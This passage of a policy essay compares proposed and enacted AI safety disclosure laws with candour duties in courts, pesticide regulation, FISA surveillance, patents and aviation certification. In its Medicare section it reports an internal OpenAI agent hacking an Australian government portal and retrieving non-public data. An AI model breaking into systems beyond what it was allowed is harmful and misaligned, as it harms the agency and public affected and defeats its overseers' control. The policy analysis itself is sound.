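The ban on false impressions comes closer to a duty of fair presentation than anything in SB 53's list of required contents. A developer can create a false impression using only true statements, for example by describing nine reassuring tests at length and mentioning a worrying tenth only in an appendix. UKIP did much the same with its internal report.

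However, Section 4(e) is narrow. It applies only if the developer acts knowingly, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It also covers only the published report, not incident reports or the summaries of internal risks that a large developer would send to the Commerce Department. A separate federal law makes it a crime to lie deliberately to government officials, so a developer could not safely falsify these documents, but that law does not create a general duty to volunteer bad news.

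Section 5 goes further, but only for "very large" developers, defined as those that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, an outside evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security. The evaluator would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

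At least every six months, the evaluator would send an assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay an unwelcome one. A responsible partner at the evaluator would have to certify that the report "does not omit any material information". The developer would then tell the evaluator how it planned to fix any problems, and the evaluator would give an opinion on whether the fixes were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer would send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report summarising the main findings and including the evaluator's opinion.

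A developer that made a "material misrepresentation or omission" in the post-assessment report would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued, or up to $365 million over a year. Section 5 has no explicit requirement that the omission be deliberate, so on this point the bill comes close to the duty of candour owed to a court.

The penalty applies to the developer's summary, which the government hardly needs, because the Under Secretary would already have the evaluator's full assessment and could compare the two. The more dangerous omissions would happen earlier, in what the developer told the evaluator, but at that stage the bill requires only that the developer give access to information "upon request".

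Suppose that a researcher at a very large developer runs an experiment outside the framework and finds that an unreleased model can break into a water company's control system. The evaluator is not told and does not ask. It honestly certifies that its report omits nothing material, and the developer summarises that report accurately. Nobody has clearly broken Section 5, but an applicant for an ex parte order would have had to disclose the finding. An evaluator could reduce the problem by making a standing request for all information bearing on catastrophic risk, since refusing it would be a violation. The bill does not require such requests, though the Under Secretary could perhaps require them by regulation.

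The duty to correct also falls mainly on the evaluator. If the evaluator determines that a statement in an earlier post-assessment report is no longer accurate, it must tell the Under Secretary within seven days. The developer must respond, but Section 5 does not require it to report the inaccuracy first, whereas an English court would.

The developer would choose the evaluator and presumably pay it, although Section 5 sets no terms for the fee. By contrast, Section 4 does set terms for a separate annual audit of whether large developers follow their frameworks. The developer may pay that auditor but may not make any payment depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves licensed evaluators' conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write.

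An evaluator that wanted repeat business would have some reason to be lenient with its client. But the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. So the evaluator would also have a reason to record its doubts. It would have less to fear from lawsuits, because people harmed by a model could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

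Anthropic has circulated a rival draft in Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, the draft would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours.

### Pesticides

For decades, American pesticide makers have had a duty to volunteer adverse facts to their regulator. A company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it. Under section 6(a)(2) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company that later has "additional factual information regarding unreasonable adverse effects on the environment" must submit it to the agency. The Act defines these effects to include risks to people.

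The EPA's regulations do not let the company decide whether an effect is unreasonable. They list particular kinds of reportable information, and also require the company to report anything else that it knows, or should know, the EPA might regard as raising concerns about the registration. This requirement is much like the English test of materiality. The company generally has 30 days to report, and less time for the most serious incidents. If it stops a study early and would have had to report the results, it must tell the EPA that it stopped and why. An AI developer that abandoned a test when the results began to look bad would not have to report this under SB 53 unless its framework covered it.

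Companies applying for a registration must disclose the same kind of adverse information and flag studies whose results meet listed criteria for possible harm, so the agency does not have to find those studies in a large file by itself.

Section 6(a)(2) does not require a company to search for new harms, but the registration rules prescribe many of the studies it must carry out. Together, the section and the rules cover most of what a court asks of an applicant heard without the other side. The EPA can fine a company that fails to report, and can also threaten its registration, which is worth more to the company than the fine.

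The duty still works only if companies report honestly. In 2014 DuPont agreed to pay about $1.85 million after the EPA alleged that it had omitted 18 reports of possible harm from its application to register Imprelis, a weedkiller for lawns. The missing reports covered trials that had shown damage to trees. The agency began investigating only after states reported that trees were dying.

FIFRA's duty is easier to write than an equivalent one for AI because the EPA has detailed criteria for what counts as an adverse result in a toxicity study, such as an effect at a lower dose than earlier studies found. AI evaluation has few such settled standards, and a developer may run thousands of tests whose meaning is unclear. A catch-all duty could overwhelm a regulator with ambiguous results. But English courts face the same difficulty in large commercial disputes and deal with it by requiring the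 applicant to identify what matters.

### The five answers compared

The table sets the AI rules beside the court duty and the pesticide law.

| | Volunteer adverse facts? | Look for them? | Present them fairly? | Correct them later? | If the duty-holder falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English one-sided application | Yes, every material fact | Yes, by proper inquiry | Yes | Yes, until the other side is heard | Usually loses the order; may pay costs |
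| SB 53 (California) | Results under the developer's own framework; certain incidents | As far as its framework promises | No materially false or misleading statements; good-faith exception | No express duty for model reports | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | Similar, with a more detailed framework | Similar | Similar | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
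| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Listed contents of the Model Report; serious incidents | Yes | Partly, through random samples and outside reports | Yes, for signatories | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Results under its framework; incidents; other information if the evaluator asks | Through its framework and a licensed evaluator | No knowing false impressions in model reports; no material omissions in post-assessment reports | Mainly the evaluator's job | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
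| FIFRA (pesticides) | Yes | Through studies required for registration | Must flag adverse studies | Yes, must report new adverse information | Fines; possible action against the registration |

Larger fines would not remove the difference shown in the last column. A court cancels an order that the applicant obtained by disclosing too little, whereas a fine leaves the developer's model on the market. California has no approval to cancel under SB 53, because developers do not need the state's permission to release a model. EU law and the FRONTIER Act provide separate powers to restrict models, but neither makes restriction the normal result of incomplete disclosure.

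### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how these rules work when only the developer knows about a problem. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

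OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information.

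Australia had no rule requiring OpenAI to report sooner. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that OpenAI would support one. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported his evidence and noted that each company currently decides whether to tell a government.

SB 53 almost certainly did not require an earlier report either. Its 15-day deadline applies to four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and nothing like that happened here. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The agent got around Services Australia's controls, and the published accounts do not describe it deceiving OpenAI. Before amendments limited some categories to actual harm, SB 53 might have required OpenAI to report the breach as a loss of control.

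The EU's Code is the best candidate for a rule that required OpenAI to report the break-in. OpenAI has signed it, and Kodama and Chen list a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. If the deadline ran from 12 August, OpenAI should have reported by 17 August. But it could argue that the breach was not serious, because Australia's deputy prime minister called the information obtained "not particularly sensitive". It might also argue that the EU's AI Act did not cover the agent's model, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. Whether that argument works depends partly on which model the agent was running. A report under the Code would also have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which would not necessarily have passed it on to the Australian government.

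If the FRONTIER Act had been law, it would probably have led to an earlier report. The Act counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, but it does not define the phrase. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. OpenAI would then have had to report by about 15 August, though again to its own government and in confidence.

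The stricter models from outside AI law would not have helped much. The duty of candour to a court begins only when someone applies for an order, and OpenAI was not asking Australia for anything. A rule like the one for pesticides would not have required an application, but its usual 30-day deadline, counted from 12 August, would have been 11 September, and OpenAI sent its email on 10 September.

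It is unclear whether the email presented the facts fairly. It included the main ones, describing a "security vulnerability" and saying that a model had used it to read parts of internal files and create a small test file on the server. It also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But the government services minister said that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). An English judge would probably have expected a company in OpenAI's position to say prominently that its own agent had broken into a government system, and to make sure that the right person read it.

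In November the Australian government accepted the recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". A reporting deadline could have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record of the breach and its email. Only a duty to look for breaches could have shortened the nearly eight weeks before that, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done.

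## How one-sided applications have gone wrong

In the Kensington and Apollo cases, English judges enforced the duty of full disclosure with the help of an opponent who came to court. The duty is harder to enforce when the opponent never appears, or appears only years later. Examples from the United States include secret surveillance orders, search warrants, patents and the certification of airliners.

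### The Carter Page applications

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of eleven federal judges, decides whether the government may secretly watch people in the United States whom it suspects of working for a foreign power. Only the government appears before the court. To approve the surveillance, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can ask the court to renew it.

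FISA surveillance orders have no return hearing, because the target does not normally know about the order. In Senate testimony, *DOJ OIG FISA Report* (2019), Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's Inspector General (its internal watchdog), pointed out that a court can sometimes hear a later challenge to an ordinary wiretap or search warrant. But nobody had ever tested a FISA surveillance order in that way.

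The government's duty resembles the English one. FBI policy requires a "full and accurate" account of the facts in every application. Judge Rosemary Collyer, who presided over the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, wrote of a "heightened duty of candor" in *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2019). She explained that the judge decides on the facts the applicant submits, so the court can act as a check on the government only if the government discloses every material fact it has.

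In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order against Carter Page, who had been connected with Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and the court renewed it in January, April and June 2017. In August 2016 FBI lawyers had thought the evidence was a "close call". They went ahead in September, after the Bureau received reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, about Page's alleged dealings with Russian officials. The applications relied entirely on Steele's reports for the allegation that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election.

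Horowitz found seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application and 17 in total by the last. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI information that raised serious doubts about Steele's reports. The agents did not pass it to the Justice Department lawyers who drafted the applications, and none of the three renewals mentioned it. All four applications also left out Page's history with another American agency, which had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. Page had told that agency about his contacts with certain Russian intelligence officers, including one contact that overlapped with the FBI's case against him. An employee there had judged him candid.

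Each renewal was an obvious chance for the FBI to correct its account, as an English applicant would have had to do, but the number of errors grew. According to Collyer, one of the FBI's lawyers apparently tried to mislead an agent about whether Page had been a source for the other agency. The FBI was preparing the last application at the time, and the agent was going to swear to it.

Horowitz's staff reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. Their report, published in December 2019, just over three years after the first order, found no evidence that the case agents had deliberately misled anyone, but the staff received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. Horowitz declined to guess whether the court would have refused the orders if it had known everything. He concluded that the agents had paid too little attention to facts that pointed away from probable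 cause. One would expect this failing in investigators who believed in their case and had nobody arguing the other side.

The agents had strong reasons to be careful. They told Horowitz's staff they had expected close scrutiny, and senior FBI officials knew about the investigation. But the case was unusual, and errors in four applications about one man cannot show how the FBI handled applications about other people.

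### Twenty-nine other applications

Horowitz's office, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), looked into that next and published the results in its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). Under the Woods Procedures, an agent must keep a file with a document to support every factual statement in a surveillance application, and a supervisor must check the file and sign for it. The FBI adopted the procedures in 2001, after the court complained about errors in 75 applications.

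Justice Department auditors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications to watch or search Americans, out of 3,399 over five years. For four of them, the FBI could not find the original Woods File, which holds the documents supporting an application's factual claims. In each of the other 25, the auditors found apparent errors or facts without adequate support, about 20 per application on average.

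Government lawyers then checked the 29 applications against the FBI's wider records and reported 209 errors to the court. They classed four as material. In one of these, the target had made remarks about an organisation to provoke a reaction from law enforcement, but the application said only that the target supported the organisation. Many of the other errors were minor, including 42 wrong dates. But one application said a target had returned from the country that worried investigators, when the supporting document named a country on a different continent. The lawyers classed that error as immaterial, though it sounds more serious.

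A writer for Lawfare, a website about national security law, objected that most of the mistakes were technical and that none had affected the court's decision on any application. This is a fair reason not to treat all 209 errors as alarming. However, the Justice Department, which had filed the applications, judged the errors harmless, whereas an English court would have made that judgement itself.

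The audit was also narrower than the Page investigation. DOJ OIG checked whether documents in the file supported what the FBI had told the court, but did not look for relevant facts that the FBI had left out, so an application could pass and still omit everything in the target's favour. The sample was not random and cannot be used to calculate an error rate for all 3,399 applications. Even so, the audit makes the Page case hard to dismiss as an isolated failure. The FBI had been running a detailed self-checking system for well over a decade, and its supervisors had signed off on files that did not support the applications.

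### The court's response and the new rules

Collyer issued her order eight days after the government gave the court Horowitz's report. She wrote that the errors cast doubt on the reliability of other FBI applications. The court then brought in an outside lawyer, David Kris, to assess the FBI's plans for improvement. He sent his proposals on 15 January 2020, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2020) gave the government until the end of the month to respond. In April, after the auditors' first findings, the court still relied on the applicant to assess itself, ordering the Justice Department to say whether any of the 29 applications contained material misstatements or omissions.

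Kris was acting as an *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court"), an outsider who advises the judges. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the judges must appoint an amicus if an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless they find an appointment inappropriate. Since April 2024 they must normally also appoint one to help review the certifications for Section 702, a programme that collects the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers. They may appoint one in any other case.

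In 2024 the surveillance court and its appeal court made seven amicus appointments, of five people. The surveillance court received 352 applications that year, not counting the Section 702 certifications. An amicus may argue for the privacy of the people under surveillance, which partly makes up for the absence of an opposing party. But the rules that require an appointment concern questions of law and the Section 702 programme. The problems with the Page applications were factual, and a routine application with a misleading account of the facts would not trigger either rule.

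Congress tightened the duty of disclosure in the same 2024 law. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, lists the main changes. Every application must now include a certificate that it is accurate and complete. It must also include any potentially exculpatory information the applicant knows about, unless that information repeats what the application already contains. An application that relies on press reports or material from political sources must identify where the information came from. The same judge should generally hear all requests to extend surveillance of an American. Officials who deliberately mislead the court face suspension without pay or dismissal.

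These rules respond closely to the Page case, but the duty to reveal exculpatory facts is narrower than the English duty because it covers only what the applicant knows. The law also requires the court to appoint attorneys to review applications for electronic surveillance. Their review could be valuable, but it would have caught the worst omissions about Page only if they had been able to examine material outside the application. Horowitz's findings predate the changes, so they cannot show whether the changes work.

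Outsiders could judge more easily if they could read the court's opinions. The 2024 law set a 180-day deadline for reviewing important opinions for release. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that the deadline for one opinion had passed almost two weeks earlier without publication.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection continues under a one-year certification that the court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and by 18 November Congress had not decided whether to renew the programme through the annual defence bill. The government used a different power against Page, one that requires a separate court order for each target.

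### Search warrants and the approval rate

Police officers apply for search warrants in much the same way. An officer swears to the facts, and a judge decides without hearing from the person whose home or phone the police want to search. That person may be able to object later, particularly if there is a prosecution. A defendant can seek to exclude the evidence by showing that the officer lied, or was reckless about the truth, on a point needed to justify the warrant.

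de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, studied how judges review these applications, using records from an electronic system. As de Figueiredo and his co-authors summarise the results, judges eventually approved 98% of applications and approved over 93% on first submission. The median review took three minutes. In one case out of ten, the judge opened, reviewed and approved the warrant within a minute.

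The approval rate is the less informative of these figures. Suppose judges in two counties each receive 100 applications. In the first county, police supervisors and prosecutors have already thrown out the weak ones, so 98 deserve approval, and a careful judge approves exactly those. In the second, nobody screens the applications and only 70 deserve approval, but a careless judge approves 98. The approval rate is 98% in both counties, so distinguishing them requires knowing how many bad applications each judge approved.

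The surveillance court's approval rate for final applications can also mislead, because it leaves out drafts that were changed or withdrawn. The Department of Justice (2026) reported to Congress that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that asked for electronic surveillance, and modified the proposed orders in only eight. But the court's rules require the government to submit a draft at least a week before it wants a decision, and the government often rewrites or withdraws the draft after hearing the judge's concerns. Counting drafts, the court received 257 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. It granted 157 orders as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and refused three applications outright, so the judges changed or refused about 39% of what the government first asked for.

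In January 2025, the court refused an application involving a classified surveillance technique. According to ODNI, the FBI had not shown probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or facilities the FBI wanted to watch. A judge can find this kind of gap by comparing the application with the legal test. But the same court approved all four applications against Page, because a judge cannot tell from an application alone that a fact has been left out.

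The review times for search warrants are harder to explain away. De Figueiredo and his co-authors took length and complexity into account, since a short, routine application may need only a minute, and their analysis still suggested that judges had approved many warrants without reading them carefully or in full.

The study's timings undermine the assumption that a neutral reader will make up for the missing opponent by being especially sceptical. Someone whose job was to argue against the warrant would at least have to read it, but with so many decisions made so quickly, providing such a person every time would be very expensive. The study does not show how many of the officers' statements were false or incomplete, or how many searches were unjustified. Even a judge who spent an hour on each application would have had only the officer's account.

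### Patents and the flood of references

The patent system shows what can happen when the law enforces candour harshly. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent, and usually hears only from the applicant. Competitors, whom the patent may shut out of a market, and the public, who may pay more, usually take no part. The applicant must therefore disclose what it knows that is material to the decision, especially "prior art" (earlier patents and publications that might show the invention is not new).

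If a patent owner sues a competitor, the competitor can argue that the owner deceived the Patent Office, a defence called inequitable conduct. A court that accepts this defence can refuse to enforce the whole patent, even if the owner hid only one document.

The leading case concerned Abbott, a healthcare company with a patent on a sensor for testing blood without a protective membrane. An earlier Abbott patent was an obstacle to getting the new one because it described the membrane as optional. In 1997 Abbott told the American examiner that an expert reader would nevertheless have understood the earlier patent to require a membrane for whole blood. Midpage's case summary, *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Co*, recounts that Abbott did not mention it had told the European Patent Office the membrane was optional. The contradiction emerged when Abbott was in court with its competitors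 over the patent, and in 2008 the trial judge held the patent unenforceable.

Abbott's competitors had a strong reason to compare what it told the American and European patent offices. The American examiner was working from the American file and heard only from Abbott. An opponent at that stage could probably have found the European briefs, since they were in the European patent office's records.

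In 2011 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, used the dispute to rewrite the law. Courts had been willing to accept weak evidence of intent if the hidden information was important enough, and less important information if the evidence of intent was strong. The judges thought this had made the defence too easy to raise. In a passage quoted by the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2011), they complained that patent lawyers "regularly bury PTO examiners with a deluge of prior art references", most of little value. The lawyers did this to protect themselves, since nobody could accuse them of hiding a document they had sent in. The court compared the threat of an accusation to the shadow of a hangman's noose, according to *Prosecutors Rejoice! Federal Circuit "Tightens the Standards" En Banc for Inequitable Conduct* (2011).

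Noonan (2011) sets out the new test. An omitted reference now counts as material only if the Patent Office would have refused the patent claim had it known about it. The competitor must also prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the applicant specifically intended to deceive, and a strong showing on one point can no longer make up for a weak one on the other. (The court made an exception to the first requirement for egregious misconduct, such as filing a plainly false affidavit.)

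The judges were describing lawyers' habits and did not measure them, so how much excess material applicants submit remains uncertain. But if the penalty for leaving something out is severe and there is none for including too much, a cautious applicant will include everything, and an examiner with limited time may miss the one reference that matters.

English courts still penalise applicants for omissions that would have made no difference, although the Federal Circuit has stopped doing so in most cases. But submitting excessive numbers of documents gives an applicant in England little protection, because the applicant must also point the judge to the ones that matter. A legislature that fined AI developers heavily for incomplete disclosure would similarly need to require them to point out the important documents.

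### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before an airline can fly it, and the manufacturer supplies much of the evidence. Certification is the closest of these procedures to arrangement A because the company wants permission to sell its product and the passengers have no representative of their own.

The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first told the FAA group responsible for pilot training that MCAS would operate only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre. Boeing's engineers later extended it to much lower speeds, including those soon after take-off. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed the change in a flight simulator, but he and a colleague did not tell the FAA group.

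In July 2017 the group published its training requirements without mentioning MCAS, and US airlines' manuals also left it out. The omission helped Boeing commercially, because it wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the new aircraft without expensive simulator training. Boeing admitted these facts in a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, which had charged it with conspiring to defraud the United States.

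Other Boeing employees had disclosed the wider use of MCAS to the FAA staff who decided whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards. The FAA staff who were setting the training requirements were a different group, and they did not have this information.

The training group learned of the change nearly two years after the chief technical pilot noticed it, and only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. The two accidents killed 346 people (Insurance Journal, 2026).

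Someone whose job was to oppose certification could have asked under what conditions MCAS operated and what would happen if it operated by mistake. With a simulator, they might have noticed what the chief technical pilot noticed. Even talking to the FAA's own airworthiness staff might have been enough. But they would have had to pick MCAS out of all the systems on a large aircraft while Boeing was presenting it as unimportant.

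The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial. The company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve the deal (Fortune, 2025). On 29 May 2025 the government reached a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing instead, according to the Department of Justice. The agreement required $1.1 billion in fines and a programme of remedial measures, according to the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court.

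O'Connor dismissed the charge that November at the government's request. FlightGlobal reports that he doubted the agreement served the public interest and agreed with the victims' lawyers that it did not secure the accountability needed for safe flying, but concluded that he could not refuse. Relatives of the dead challenged the dismissal, and the appeals court ruled against them on 31 March 2026, more than nine years after the simulator session.

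No court has therefore tested the full case against Boeing. The government itself argued that a jury might have acquitted the company, and in 2022 a jury acquitted the company's former chief technical pilot of fraud. No one can know what training the FAA group would have required if it had known about the change, or whether that training would have saved either aircraft. Boeing's admissions are enough to establish that a regulator with its own engineers and the legal power to refuse made an important decision without knowing a fact that the applicant knew.

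### Who found the missing facts

| Submission | What the decision-maker did not know | Who found it | How long it took | What an opponent would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter Page applications | Doubts about Steele's reports; Page's history with another agency | The Inspector General | Just over three years from the first application | Access to FBI files |
| 29 other surveillance applications | Errors and missing context | The Inspector General's auditors, then government lawyers | Between about six months and more than five years | Access to the supporting documents |
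| Abbott's patent | Abbott's contrary statements in Europe | Competitors, in a lawsuit | About 11 years to the trial judge's ruling | The European patent file |
| Boeing 737 MAX | MCAS's use at low speeds | The FAA training group, after a crash | Nearly two years | A simulator, or help from other FAA staff |

In each of these cases, the people who found the missing fact had a reason to look for it and a source other than the applicant's account. No decision-maker found it by reading the submission more carefully. Horowitz had the FBI's files, Abbott's competitors had the company's European briefs, and the FAA group had the investigation of a fatal accident.

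Like the English law reports, the table leaves out concealment that was never discovered. It also leaves out disclosures that worked. Some FBI agents, patent applicants and aircraft manufacturers must have volunteered damaging facts, but when someone abandons an application because of such a fact, there is little public record of it. The cases show that the duty of disclosure can fail badly when there is no opponent, but not how often it does.

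They also suggest that appointing an opponent would have helped only if that person had the right access. Anyone reading the Page applications critically might have asked who was paying Steele. A Justice Department lawyer did suggest that someone connected with a rival candidate or campaign might have hired him, and the FBI's leaders considered this and went ahead. But critical reading could not have revealed what Steele's main source told the FBI in January 2017. To learn that, an opponent would have needed either the Bureau's files or the right to question the agents, with some assurance of a truthful answer.

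An opponent would also have been short of time. Horowitz's staff conducted more than 170 interviews, which an opponent could hardly do before an urgent application or during a 90-day order. With only a few days, an opponent would have had to choose a handful of questions. A good one would have been "Has this man ever helped another American agency?", which the FBI could already answer.

An AI developer's private test results are more like the FBI's files than like Abbott's European briefs, because no other office is likely to hold a copy. If a developer leaves an alarming experiment out of its safety submission, an opponent who received only the submission would be in much the same position as the judge who approved the surveillance of Page.

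## Kinds of opposing party and how they have worked

Many outsiders might examine a safety submission without being opponents. An opposing party has to pass four tests:

- Duty: it must argue against the submission.
- Access: it can see the evidence behind the submission, as well as the submission itself.
- Independence: the submitter neither appoints it nor pays it.
- Reply: it can appeal against the decision, or make the decision-maker answer its arguments with reasons.

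Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model cannot guide a novice through making a biological weapon. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised in its own framework. An independent evaluator would run further tests and report the results, good or bad. An expert adviser would explain to the regulator what the results meant. A red team would try to make the model give the dangerous instructions. A member of the public could submit hostile comments, but would have read only what the developer had published.

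An opposing party would tell the regulator to reject the claim. It might point out that the novices in the developer's trial had only two days with the model, demand the records of any longer trial, and hire a red team to look for more evidence. If the regulator accepted the claim anyway, it would have to explain why two days was enough.

The tests concern the terms of the job, not the temperament of the person doing it. A sharp evaluator may damage a weak submission more than a lazy opponent would. Some roles fall in between. For example, the *amici* in the American surveillance court may argue for the target's privacy, but the judges appoint them mainly to address questions of law.

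### Special advocates

Britain has had state-appointed lawyers to challenge secret evidence since 1997. In a closed material procedure, a court considers evidence that one party, usually the government, cannot show the other without harming national security. The excluded party and its ordinary lawyers stay outside, and a security-cleared barrister called a special advocate argues for them. Mr Justice Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, explained that special advocates represent the excluded party's interests but do not take its instructions.

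A special advocate can talk freely with the excluded party only until he reads the secret material. After that he needs permission, according to the UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024). The government checks proposed messages first. Suppose a secret report places a claimant at a meeting in Karachi on 3 March. The claimant may have a hospital bill showing that he was in Leeds, but the advocate cannot ask where he was that day without revealing what is in the report. Special advocates complained that their input often arrived too late to be useful, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), a review by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley.

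An opponent in an AI case would have no single client with an alibi, so this limit would matter less. But like special advocates, it might have trouble using experts. Special advocates can call expert witnesses, but they told Ouseley that this power was largely illusory and that they had used it in only one set of cases. An opponent who had read a confidential evaluation of what a model knows about pathogens could not freely consult a virologist about it.

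Even so, special advocates have won cases that the excluded party could not have brought. After a leak of data about Afghans seeking to move to Britain, the government set up a relocation scheme but left out a judge and a journalist whom the data identified. Neither knew about the decision. Special advocates challenged it in closed proceedings and won in April 2024 (Inner Temple Library, *Divisional Court publishes CLOSED judgment in successful challenge against exclusion*, 2025). Special advocates also argued appeals on behalf of Afghans who did not know about the appeals (Doughty Street Chambers, *Secret Court of Appeal judgment addressing the Afghan data leak*, 2025). This is encouraging for arrangement A, where the absent public may also be unaware of the proceedings.

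Ouseley concluded that the closed procedure was broadly doing what Parliament intended and that courts could not have tried some claims properly without it. But he also found that far more cases settled than expected. In the cases he reviewed, the government had not fought any damages claim to trial under the procedure, and it routinely objected when special advocates asked to attend mediation. The claimant's lawyers therefore had to negotiate without the only people on their side who had seen the secret evidence.

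Ouseley recommended letting the advocates attend these talks, but the UK government refused, arguing that the talks dealt with open matters and that an advocate might accidentally disclose something secret. A regulator and a developer could likewise settle most questions in private meetings before any formal decision, and an opponent who joined only at the formal stage would be too late to influence the outcome.

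Special advocates have had the most trouble with independence. The Attorney General, who is also the government's chief legal adviser, appoints them to argue against the government. In the early 2000s some terrorism suspects distrusted the arrangement so much that they refused to take part. Since a parliamentary inquiry in 2005, the excluded party has nearly always chosen its own advocate. But the government first checks whether the advocate learned anything in earlier cases that he might accidentally reveal. This check can take weeks and can rule out the person chosen. Ouseley thought it need not be automatic, but the government insists on it for every appointment.

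The government can also weaken its opponents by neglecting them. In 2012 a minister told Parliament that a searchable database of closed judgments was nearly ready. It was still not available when Ouseley reported ten years later. He found that no special advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used the secure library of paper copies at the Royal Courts of Justice. He called the shortage of staff and facilities a "significant multi-faceted defect".

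In April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those in practice, told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new cases until the government fixed such problems. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), by one of the longest-serving advocates, added that their pay rates had not changed since 2001. In May the government published its response to Ouseley, accepting many of his recommendations, including the database. In July almost every special advocate signed a letter calling the response disappointing, the UK Human Rights Blog reported. The government was recruiting again by 2025, when 3 Raymond Buildings' *Attorney General's Panel of Special Advocates* (2025) announced that one of the chambers' barristers had joined the panel.

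A more dramatic failure followed in January 2026. Rachel Toney was a special advocate for Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay who accuses British intelligence of complicity in his torture. She thought the government was planning too narrow a search for relevant documents. She argued for a wider one, using secret files she had kept from a similar case that showed how the government had searched before. In December Chamberlain ruled in her favour on the scope of disclosure.

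Lawyers at the intelligence agencies objected to her use of the old files and discussed reporting her to her professional regulator. On 20 January, about an hour after emailing her, government staff went to her chambers while she was out. One of them was on the legal team acting against al-Libi. They opened her safe, took the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop.

Chamberlain called the presence of someone from the opposing team "glaringly inappropriate", though he did not find that anyone had acted unlawfully or for an improper purpose, and no lawyer on the government's side had read the files. He also thought that the Special Advocates' Support Office, a supposedly independent unit inside the government's legal department, should have resisted much more strongly. The head of the department apologised for "a collective failure", and Toney got her files back in time for the next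 hearing.

This conflict is less severe when the state pays someone to oppose a private company. It could return if the government wanted the company's model on the market.

Toney's files also show an advantage of using the same opponents repeatedly. Chamberlain noted that special advocates have sometimes used what they learned in one case to catch the government breaking its duty of disclosure in another. (He held that they need permission from the court or the government to reuse the documents.) An opponent who dealt with every frontier developer might similarly notice that one of them had left out a kind of test that all the others had reported.

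### Consumer advocates

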